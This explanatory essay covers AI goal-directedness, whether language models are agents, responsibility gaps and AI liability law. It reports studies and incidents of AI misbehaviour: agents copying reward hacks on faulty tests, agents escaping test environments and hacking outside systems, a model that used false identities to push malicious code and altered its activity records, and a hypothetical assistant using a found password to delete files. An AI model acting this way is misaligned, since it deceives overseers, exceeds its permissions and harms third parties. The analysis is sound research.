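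MacDermott and colleagues did not test any language models. They also warn against scoring a model on the text it writes, because every deterministic system gets the maximum score if any preference over its own outputs can count as its goal. A tester therefore has to choose outcomes outside the text, such as whether parcels arrive.

A low score can also come from a lack of skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore measure how fully a model uses the abilities it has:

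goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

In one task, the model was given three to five blocks and had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but each reading had a typical error of 10% of the block's height. The researchers also tested how accurately the model could measure a block when that was its only task, then simulated the towers it would have built with that accuracy. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, the simulated ones 17 cm and the model's actual towers 16.5 cm. The model's goal-directedness would then be (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75.

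Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks. Most fell short of full goal-directedness. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and started building anyway. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests that the score reflects something about the model and not just the task.

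These scores concern only the goal in the instructions. Developers may also train a model to keep its answers short, and a model that skips measurements may be pursuing that goal instead.

The ranking is now out of date. The study left out models that reason at length before acting, because they often made up the environment's responses, and nobody seems to have published a rerun on late-2026 models. The formula and the distinction between having an ability and using it can still be applied to newer models.

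*Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026) counts how often models playing the board game Risk mentioned the final objective in their plans, which is a more recent but cruder measure. Across 946 saved plans, the objective appeared in 58.5% of Gemini's, 3.1% of Claude's and 0.4% of GPT-5.1's. Models gained an average of 5.2 territories on turns when the plan mentioned the objective, compared with 4.1 on other turns. However, Gemini mentioned it more often as it approached victory, so the mentions may partly be a result of success rather than a cause. The measure can also miss goals that a model pursues without writing them down.

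### World models and internal maps

Miehling and colleagues credited language models only with correlations between prompts and responses, which fall short of a model of what actions cause. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a policy that contains an accurate model of how its environment responds to its actions.

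The proof uses the agent's choices between goals. In a simplified version, a tester wants to find the probability the agent assigns to the warehouse answering an email. The tester offers two goals, "get at most 7 answers to 10 emails" and "get more than 7", and sees which one the agent pursues. If the chance of an answer is 0.8, a competent agent pursues "more than 7". When the tester raises the threshold to 8, the agent switches to "at most 8". From the threshold at which the agent switches, the tester can infer that it assigns a probability of about 0.8.

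The recovered model becomes more accurate as the agent handles longer goals. If p is the true probability, n the number of steps and δ the agent's failure rate relative to the best possible agent, the error is at most:

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For p = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, the value is 0.20 with 11 steps and 0.06 with 101 steps. An agent that pursues only immediate results does not need such a model.

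Richens and colleagues tested a version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and recovered good models even from agents that failed completely at some goals. They tested no language models. The theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment, although a follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends it to agents that see only part of the state. The theorem also shows only that the policy contains the information, not that the agent plans with it. The term "world model" is loose, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that even a plain policy can count as implicitly containing one.

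The theorem concerns new goals in a familiar environment, while the adaptation test changes the environment. Richens and Everitt had earlier proved that an agent able to adapt to enough such changes must have learned a causal model, which takes strictly more knowledge than handling new goals does. An agent that completes many different tasks may therefore still fail the adaptation test.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model. The model had to reach a target square on grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, and it could see the whole of each grid. It chose a best move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

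When a key opened a door on the way to the target, the model fetched the key and reached the target every time. When the researchers removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards it. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games. If so, training left it with a tendency that competes with the goal in its instructions.

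The researchers also trained a separate program to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The reconstructions were about 75% accurate before the model reasoned and 60% afterwards, and they blurred the positions of the model and the target. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed one. This suggests that many failures came from an inaccurate internal map of the grid rather than weak pursuit of the goal, though some of these moves may have fit the reconstruction by chance, since an open grid often has two equally good moves. The researchers could not reliably change the model's moves by editing its internal activity, so they have not shown that the model uses this map to choose its moves.

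### Disputes over whether language models are agents

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, say that language models are not autonomous agents. They apply the three conditions that Barandiaran and other colleagues set out in 2009:

- **Individuality:** a language model is not the product of its own activity, and its activity does not even affect it directly.
- **Normativity:** it does not generate its own norms or goals.
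- **Being the source of its interactions:** it fails this condition in part, because it neither originates nor sustains its exchanges with the world.

They describe a language model instead as a "library-that-talks", which can carry out purposeful tasks without having a purpose of its own. They are just as critical of people who dismiss language models as mere statistics, because this view hides what these systems can do and the risks they pose.

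The claim that a model's activity does not affect it is true of the frozen weights, but less so of an agent that rereads its notes every morning. The objection that a model's goals are not its own is harder to answer, since somebody else supplies both the training and the task. It does not apply to the definition used by Miehling and colleagues, which requires only that an agent have freedom over means. This weaker sense of agency is enough for an investigator who wants to know why an agent emailed a warehouse, but whether the agent has interests of its own depends on the stronger sense, in which its goals must also be its own.

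*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) replaces the yes-or-no question of whether a system is an agent with a profile of four graded properties: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Giving the delivery agent access to the company's bank account would greatly increase its efficacy (its power to affect its surroundings) without changing the model. A profile therefore helps in deciding how closely to supervise a system, but it does not show whether the system acts because of the outcomes.

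Chiappetta and Mahari's test, described in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), gives systems a score for purpose. A system with no goal scores 0. One that can restate a goal but is easily diverted scores 1, and one that keeps to its goal within a single context or over a short period scores 2.

List leaves open whether any current system has free will, though he cites Martela, who argues that agents built on language models already have a functional kind of free will. Critics object that a language model has no beliefs, because it gives different users inconsistent answers and only produces statistically likely text. List replies, following Levinstein and Herrmann, that accurate internal representations help a system predict text, so training may produce states that work as beliefs. Whether it has done so is largely an empirical question.

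The blurred maps in Arghal and colleagues' results are some evidence of belief-like states, but List's third condition requires such states to make the difference to what the system does, and the editing experiments did not establish this. Changing the instructions is an easier test. If an agent reliably pursues whichever goal it receives, by means that suit that goal, its goal state seems to control its actions. The result with the useless key shows that this control can be incomplete.

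### Cheating that spreads through a team

Companies increasingly run language-model agents in teams, which raises the question of whether to judge the team or its members. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it wrote code to pass the faulty test anyway.

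In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, with labels showing whether an automatic check had accepted it. These results are for one model, GPT-5.6 Luna:

| Situation | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Record shows only honest work | 4% |
| Record shows a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| Record shows a cheat that an AI reviewer almost always rejected | 34% |
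| New problem with an empty record, after seeing an accepted cheat earlier in the conversation | 70% |
| New problem with an empty record, after an empty record earlier in the conversation | 32% |

The weights were the same throughout, so anyone who tested the model only on its own would have badly underestimated how often it would cheat in a team. Much of the effect depended on the conversation. When fresh agents took over with only the first agents' notes, 39% cheated, close to the 32% among those whose predecessors had seen an empty record.

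Other models behaved differently. When the record showed one accepted cheat, 86% of GPT-4.1 agents cheated, up from 9%, while GPT-5.6 Terra's share increased less, to 58% from 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. That result may not hold in other settings, because another 2026 study, which Vaid cites, found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

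Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours. One agent in each network cheated on purpose. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

None of this makes the team an agent. Flu spreads through an office in much the same way, without the office trying to spread it. To count as an agent, the team as a whole would have to change its behaviour when cheating stopped serving one of the team's goals. The evidence suggests it would not. Most agents still copied a cheat when told in a note that an audit had reversed its acceptance, although the share fell from 96% to 68%. In the networks, cheating spread even without acceptance labels.

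The causal model should still include the team's record and the people who designed it. One sentence in the team instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Agents working alone with that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and no such sentence cheated in 4 of 68. Whoever wrote the sentence made cheating much more likely before any agent had seen another one cheat. After an honest agent warned its team, 20% cheated if the record did not label the cheat, but 82% did if it showed the cheat as accepted.

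Other teams might qualify as agents. Miehling and colleagues argue that a system of fairly simple agents can have collective agency that its members lack. A team that shares a plan and reassigns work when the plan fails would be a good candidate. A tester could change what the team's work achieves and see whether the team adjusts in ways the same agents do not when working separately.

### Agents that left their test environments

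In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems (Reuters, December 2026). The same Reuters article relayed a Bloomberg report of planned European investigations. Fourie writes that some of the agents' actions were illegal and that nobody had attributed them to the companies or to the developers who set up the tests.

Fourie also describes a disclosure by the UK's AI Security Institute that Mythos 5, an unreleased Anthropic model, created false identities during a cybersecurity test and tried to persuade a software maintainer to approve malicious code. When challenged, the model altered its earlier activity to look harmless.

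Fourie considers this anecdotal evidence of instrumental goals, which nobody programmed but which a system pursues because they help with its assigned goal. Testers could check this with the adaptation test, by rerunning the task in a sealed copy of the environment where the other systems contain nothing useful. If the agent learns this and stops trying to enter them, it was entering them as a means to its task. In 2025, Everitt and colleagues found models that did too little to achieve their goals. The incidents above suggest that doing too much can be the more serious problem.

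Fourie suggests that people may be unable to attribute such effects to human actions. That is too strong as a claim about causes, because people chose the task, the tools and the barriers. The three conditions of responsibility apply to several parties:

| | Control | Causation | Foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | It selected the steps, and probably had others open to it | Its actions led directly to the intrusion | Uncertain |
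| The staff who ran the test | They set the task and the agent's access | Tighter isolation might have kept the agent inside | Depends on what earlier tests had shown |
| The company's managers | They decided how much to spend on containment and monitoring | Their decisions shaped the test | Much stronger after the first escape |
| The owner of the other system | It controlled its own security | A weakness there may have helped the agent | It could expect attacks, but probably not this one |

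It is unclear whether Mythos 5 foresaw objections, because its behaviour alone does not reveal its beliefs. It altered the record of its earlier activity, which suggests it foresaw that people would object to that activity. But it could have learned in training that harmless-looking records lead to success, without foreseeing any objections. Even a system that did foresee objections might not understand why the harm was wrong, and List requires that understanding for moral responsibility.

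What the company could have foreseen depends partly on whether an investigator looks at one test or the whole testing programme. Suppose N is 100, each test run has a 0.001 chance of an escape, and better isolation would cut that chance to 0.00005 at an extra cost of 10. The figures below assume that the runs are independent and that the cost of isolation covers all of them.

| | One run | 500 runs |
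|---|---|---|
| Chance of an escape with current isolation | 0.001 | 0.394 |
| Chance with better isolation | 0.00005 | 0.025 |
| Degree of blameworthiness | 0.0009 | 0.33 |

A tester who approves one run may reasonably think an escape very unlikely, but a manager who approves 500 runs without better isolation accepts about a two-in-five chance of at least one escape. If investigators consider only the run in which the agent escaped, the company will look almost blameless.

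## Who answers when the system cannot

A manager who approves 500 test runs with weak isolation has a poor excuse if an agent escapes. But sometimes everyone involved seems to have a good excuse, and the system that did the harm cannot take the blame either. *The responsibility gap*, a 2004 paper by Andreas Matthias, gave such cases the name "responsibility gap".

Matthias starts from how people normally divide responsibility for machines. If someone lights a candle and it burns the house down, that person is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. This is because users know what a candle normally does, from a manual or common knowledge, so they control it within those limits.

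Matthias imagines an office tower's lift that keeps learning traffic patterns after it is sold. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and the executive misses a meeting, at great cost. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory, so nobody there could have predicted or prevented the wait. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept harms for which it cannot justly hold anyone responsible.

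In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons. Suppose an autonomous aircraft bombs soldiers who are plainly trying to surrender. Its programmers had warned that it might choose the wrong targets, its commander did not choose this one, and nobody can punish an aircraft. Sparrow held that armies may kill in war only if somebody can justly be held responsible for the deaths, and concluded that they should not use such weapons.

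### Testing the premises

With Sparrow's addition, the argument has four premises:

1. People are responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts.
2. Nobody has that control over what a learning system does in a particular case.
3. The system cannot be responsible either.
4. Somebody ought to be responsible for harms of this kind.

The premise that responsibility requires control is plausible for blame but false for liability. The owner of a tiger usually has to pay if it escapes and mauls someone, however good the cage was. Matthias's argument shows at most that nobody deserves blame, which leaves open who should pay. It seems to cover liability too because he deliberately treats moral and legal responsibility together.

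The claim that nobody has control is the weakest premise. Suppose the lift strands someone once in 10,000 trips, and the building has 5,000 trips a day. The manufacturer cannot predict who will be stranded, but can predict that someone will be about every other day. Matthias dismisses such statistics because they do not guarantee that a particular lift will work. But a drunk driver doesn't know whom he will hit either, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's degree of blameworthiness requires only probabilities. The manufacturer could also have added a fixed rule that sends a lift to anyone who has waited five minutes, which requires no predictions about the learned program.

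Matthias's own account of machine learning supports this reply. He stresses that a system learning by trial and error will inevitably make mistakes, and that its designer has to permit them. A designer who knowingly permits mistakes can foresee that some will happen and can often limit the damage each one does.

In another of his examples, a program diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas that have no pathologist. Its programmer has made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. Matthias thinks nobody can justly blame the programmer for a false alarm if the program's limitations were known beforehand. That seems right, but the programmer chose which errors to reduce and can explain why. The risk was justified, and the programmer clearly took it.

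Matthias's strongest example is a robot dog that learns to save battery power by galloping, and then injures a child. In 2004, its manufacturer might have had no reason to expect this. Programs have since found so many unintended shortcuts that a manufacturer today should expect some surprise like this, and could limit the robot's speed near people.

Some harms will still be ones that careful people had no reason to expect. Medicines and bridges cause such harms too. Matthias describes a case without any machine learning, in which a technician on Earth steers a Mars vehicle through a sandstorm. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. He accepts that nobody is responsible and that society bears the cost. It is unclear why it should threaten the moral framework of society if a vehicle steers itself into the same hole.

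Current systems probably cannot be responsible in the sense of deserving blame, if that requires the moral understanding List describes. This is a problem only if we accept the remaining premise, that somebody ought to be responsible. Bhargava and Velasquez reply, in the case of corporations, that a harm can occur without anyone deserving blame for it, and the same reply applies here.

### No gap, several gaps or welcome gaps

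The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich rejects the premise about control. He argues that a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon controls whether it does harm, even if the weapon selects the target, and can be responsible as the person in command. But this kind of control is not always enough to make someone responsible. Someone who lends a car to a sober, experienced friend controls whether the friend drives, but is not to blame for a crash. Himmelreich's reply is therefore strongest when the commander knew, or should have known, that the weapon was unreliable.

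Peter Königs argues that those who believe in responsibility gaps have to specify when they occur and why they matter. The demand is fair, because unpredictability alone rarely excuses anyone. A person who throws a lit firework over a wall can't tell where it will land, but that is no defence if it hurts someone. Compensation and deterrence are two obvious reasons to worry about gaps, but liability rules that don't require blame can provide both.

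Daniel Tigard also denies that technology creates a responsibility gap, but for a different reason. He regards responsibility as a flexible practice that can adapt to new technology and even include the systems themselves. For example, engineers can correct or withdraw a lift that keeps stranding people. This may prevent more long waits, but it doesn't determine who owes the executive an explanation for the earlier wait.

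Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci think the debate has treated several responsibility gaps as one. They distinguish four, and trace them to machine learning and several other causes. The remedies below are examples.

| Gap | What is missing | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person who deserves blame for the harm | Give a named person the duty and the power to prevent it |
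| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain their part in it to the people affected | Train operators to understand the system, and choose systems they can explain |
| Public accountability | An official who can justify a public decision | Keep records and give citizens a right of appeal |
| Active responsibility | People who see preventing harm as part of their job | Teach engineers about likely harms and give them time to work on them |

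Identifying which responsibility gap exists is more useful to an investigator than a general verdict on whether there is one. If the lift's manufacturer compensates the executive for the wait, for instance, there may still be nobody who can explain it. Naming a safety officer who has no power to stop the system closes none of these gaps, and the officer may become a scapegoat.

John Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps may be welcome. Suppose a hospital has one ventilator and two patients who will die without it. Whoever chooses will have done something terrible, even if the choice was right, and may carry the guilt for years. Leaving the decision to a machine could spare a doctor that burden, though somebody still has to decide how the machine ranks patients. The argument applies only to choices with no good option, so it does not excuse a firm whose system did harm that a simple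 precaution would have prevented.

### Five ways to allocate the cost

Lawmakers can decide who pays without first deciding who deserves blame. They have five main options.

| Rule | Who pays | Must the system be an agent? | Main incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Anyone whose carelessness caused the harm | No | Take the precautions a court would consider reasonable |
| Strict liability | Whoever releases or runs the system, however careful they were | No | Take worthwhile precautions, and run the system less if it still does too much harm |
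| Employer's liability | The firm that gave the system its task, if the system acted wrongly | In a weak sense, because a court has to judge its conduct | Supervise the system and limit its tasks |
| Product liability | The manufacturer, if the product was defective | No | Test, warn and update |
| Legal personhood | The system, from its own assets | Not to own assets, but penalties will change its behaviour only if it adapts to them | For the owner, keep those assets small |

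An example shows how negligence and strict liability differ. A company sells an assistant that frees up space on customers' computer drives. The assistant does 100,000 jobs a year, and ten of them each destroy files worth 5,000. A recycle bin that keeps deleted files for 30 days would prevent eight of these losses. Having a person check every deletion would prevent the other two.

| | No precautions | Recycle bin | Recycle bin and human checks |
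|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of precautions | 0 | 20,000 | 220,000 |
| Yearly losses | 50,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Total | 50,000 | 30,000 | 220,000 |

Under negligence, a court would probably expect the company to install the recycle bin but not to add the human checks. The company spends 20,000 on the bin, and the two remaining victims bear their own losses. Under strict liability, the company still installs the bin because it is the cheapest option overall, but it also pays the victims' remaining 10,000 in losses.

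The company is equally careful under both rules, but the choice of rule affects whether it stays in business. Suppose the service earns 25,000 a year before these costs and has no other value to anyone. Under negligence, the company makes a profit of 5,000, although the service's total cost to society is 5,000 more than it is worth. Under strict liability, the company would lose 5,000 and close. The economist Steven Shavell made this general point in 1980. But strict liability can also close a service whose benefits go mostly to people who don't pay for it.

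An employer's liability for employees falls between the two, because the employee must have done something wrong but the employer need not have been careless. A court that extended this rule to the assistant would have to decide whether a careful human assistant would have deleted the same files, and which actions were part of the job. An employer is normally liable for a courier who drives carelessly on a delivery, but often not for one who leaves the route to settle a private quarrel. An agent that breaks into another company's server to finish its task is hard to classify under this rule, because it pursued the right goal by means that nobody approved.

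Product liability avoids these questions by treating the assistant as a product that was less safe than people were entitled to expect. This approach suits design flaws better than misuse by a customer, which the manufacturer may have no way to prevent.

Legal personhood would let victims sue the assistant itself. If the assistant had only 1,000 in assets, victims who had lost 50,000 would share that 1,000, and the company would keep its earlier profits. Lawmakers could require the company to insure the assistant, but the company would then pay the premiums, and strict liability would achieve much the same thing more simply.

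### Arguments over AI personhood

A legal person need not be an agent. In 2017 New Zealand's parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), by Joel Leibo and other researchers, treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can divide up, so lawmakers could make an AI system answerable for its contracts without giving it a vote or deciding whether it is conscious. This would be most useful for a system that keeps running after its owner has disappeared. Courts already do something similar when they let claimants who cannot reach a ship's owner seize the ship.

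The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that AI systems should be able to own property, make contracts and sue, because a system with something to lose has a reason to cooperate with people. Whether this works depends on the system. A tester could make harmful actions cost the system money and see whether its policy changes. If the policy is frozen, a fine would take money from the system's owner without changing what the system does.

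*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, separates duties from rights. AI agents would have legal duties without needing to be legal persons, and developers would design them to obey the law. This would make it easier to hold firms liable for their AI agents as employers are for employees, since a court could find that the agent broke a duty and make the firm pay. Fourie's suggestion of legal agency for AI systems would similarly leave developers, owners and deployers responsible.

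Opponents worry mainly about how people would use the idea. Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Microsoft's AI division, argued in August 2025 that companies should avoid building systems that seem conscious, because people would start campaigning for the systems' rights. A bill introduced in Ohio the same year would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from legal personhood. In 2026 the law firm Baker Botts linked California's new rule on AI defences to a 1979 IBM remark that computers cannot be held accountable. On this view, whoever built, modified or deployed the system is accountable.

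On compensation, opponents of legal personhood for AI agents have the better case at present. Nearly every AI agent in commercial use has a company behind it that can pay, and making the agent a legal person would give that company a way to avoid paying. There is a stronger case for giving agents legal duties without personhood, because courts would have a standard for judging what an agent did, and people and firms would still have to pay.

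### The law in December 2026

California law now directly addresses the manufacturer's defence in Matthias's lift example. The governor approved the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. Such a defendant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026). TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, but LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025) records a final Assembly vote of 78 to 0.

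AB 316 removes a defence without creating new liability. A claimant still has to prove a case, usually by showing that the defendant failed to take ordinary care, and defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The lift's manufacturer could no longer argue that the lift acted by itself, but it could argue that nobody could have foreseen the wait, which is the stronger half of Matthias's argument. A jury inclined to blame the AI must put that share of the blame elsewhere, and Nguyen and colleagues found that some people put part of it on the victim.

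Members of Congress have proposed going further with the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan proposal presented in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Its sponsors released draft text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the bill would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If so, a developer could not defend itself by showing that nobody intended the model's action. Most of the bill's measures would start only after 18 months, and Congress has not passed it.

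Other proposals differ in whom they would make liable and what would happen to state laws. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators of both parties are seeking civil and criminal liability for users as well as makers. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI firms but override state AI laws, which could include AB 316. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors would let states adopt stronger protections.

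The European Union relies more on product liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which it adopted in 2024, applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Software counts as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. Several provisions bear on learning systems:

- A court that is deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning.
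- A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm the behaviour causes.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

The directive therefore rejects the idea that a system's learning excuses its manufacturer. But only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damaged property or lost data. The directive does not cover purely financial losses, or property and data used only for professional purposes. In most countries, manufacturers can still escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

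The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help with other claims. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. In February 2025 the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Claims based on carelessness still depend on the law of each member state. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps left by the withdrawal and the case for trying again.

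Regulators can also act even if nobody claims compensation. After agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked outside organisations during tests, the Commission's AI Office asked both companies for information. The office had found their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. The Commission was still assessing the companies' replies on 6 December, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). Formal investigations could begin in December, although Faisal's *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) notes that the decision may slip to January. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

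*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers doubt the EU's AI Act covers these incidents, because the Act exempts research. The Act also excludes testing before a model goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. The companies could argue that they meant to test inside a sealed environment, and the Commission could answer that the tests stopped being sealed when the agents reached other organisations' computers. Any fine would go to public funds rather than to the hacked organisations, which could not claim under the Product Liability Directive because they are businesses.

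### One deletion under several rules

Suppose the company that sells the drive-cleaning assistant built it on another firm's language model and decided against using the recycle bin. Ruth, a customer, asks the assistant to free up space on a drive she shares with her brother Colin. Colin has locked his folders, but the assistant finds his password in an old note, unlocks them and permanently deletes his family photographs and the accounts he keeps for clients. Specialists can restore the photographs for 3,000 and the accounts for 2,000.

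The developer's tests before release had shown that the model sometimes used passwords it came across, and its documentation mentioned this.

| | What they could control | What they could foresee |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Further training against using found passwords | That the model would do this somewhere, but not on this drive |
| Deployer, the company selling the assistant | The assistant's permissions, and whether deletions were permanent | Lost files, and the use of found passwords if its staff read the documentation |
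| User, Ruth | Which folders the assistant could reach | Perhaps a mistaken deletion, but hardly the use of Colin's password |

Ruth deserves little or no blame. The developer might deserve some, depending on how much further training would have cost and whether it would have worked. Most of the blame belongs to the deployer, which could have prevented a permanent loss without predicting how the assistant would reach the files. By the earlier figures, the recycle bin would have cost 20,000 a year and prevented losses of 40,000.

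In California, Colin could sue all three for negligence. None of them, including Ruth, could argue in defence that the assistant acted autonomously, because AB 316 also covers people who use AI. The deployer could argue that it did not expect the assistant to use a password, but the documentation weakens that defence, and lost files were foreseeable anyway. The developer would point to its warning, and the deployer might answer that the developer should have fixed the model instead of only warning about it.

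The other rules lead to different results:

| Rule | Photographs | Client accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Mainly the deployer | Mainly the deployer, if the court allows claims for lost business data |
| EU product liability | The deployer as manufacturer, and the developer if its model was defective | Nobody |
| Employer's liability, extended to AI agents | The deployer, since a careful human assistant would not have used the password | The deployer |
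| SAFE AI Act, as Hashim and colleagues describe it | The developer | The developer |
| Legal personhood | The assistant, as far as its assets go | The same |

The rules differ most in how they treat the developer. Making it pay would encourage it to train the model better and to require every company that builds on the model to provide a recycle bin. But unless the developer could recover the money from this deployer, the deployer would avoid the cost of its own decision. Colin's claim would be simplest if he could collect the whole sum from either firm and leave them to divide it according to what each could have prevented. EU law's exclusion of the client accounts is harder to defend here, because the same deletion destroyed both sets of files.

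Suppose the deployer had installed the recycle bin, limited the assistant's permissions and tested both precautions, and the assistant had still destroyed the files in a way no expert had thought possible. Nobody would deserve blame, and a negligence claim would fail. A claim under the EU directive might fail too, if the manufacturer could prove that nobody could have discovered the defect. Colin would then bear the loss unless the law made one of the firms strictly liable or he had insurance.
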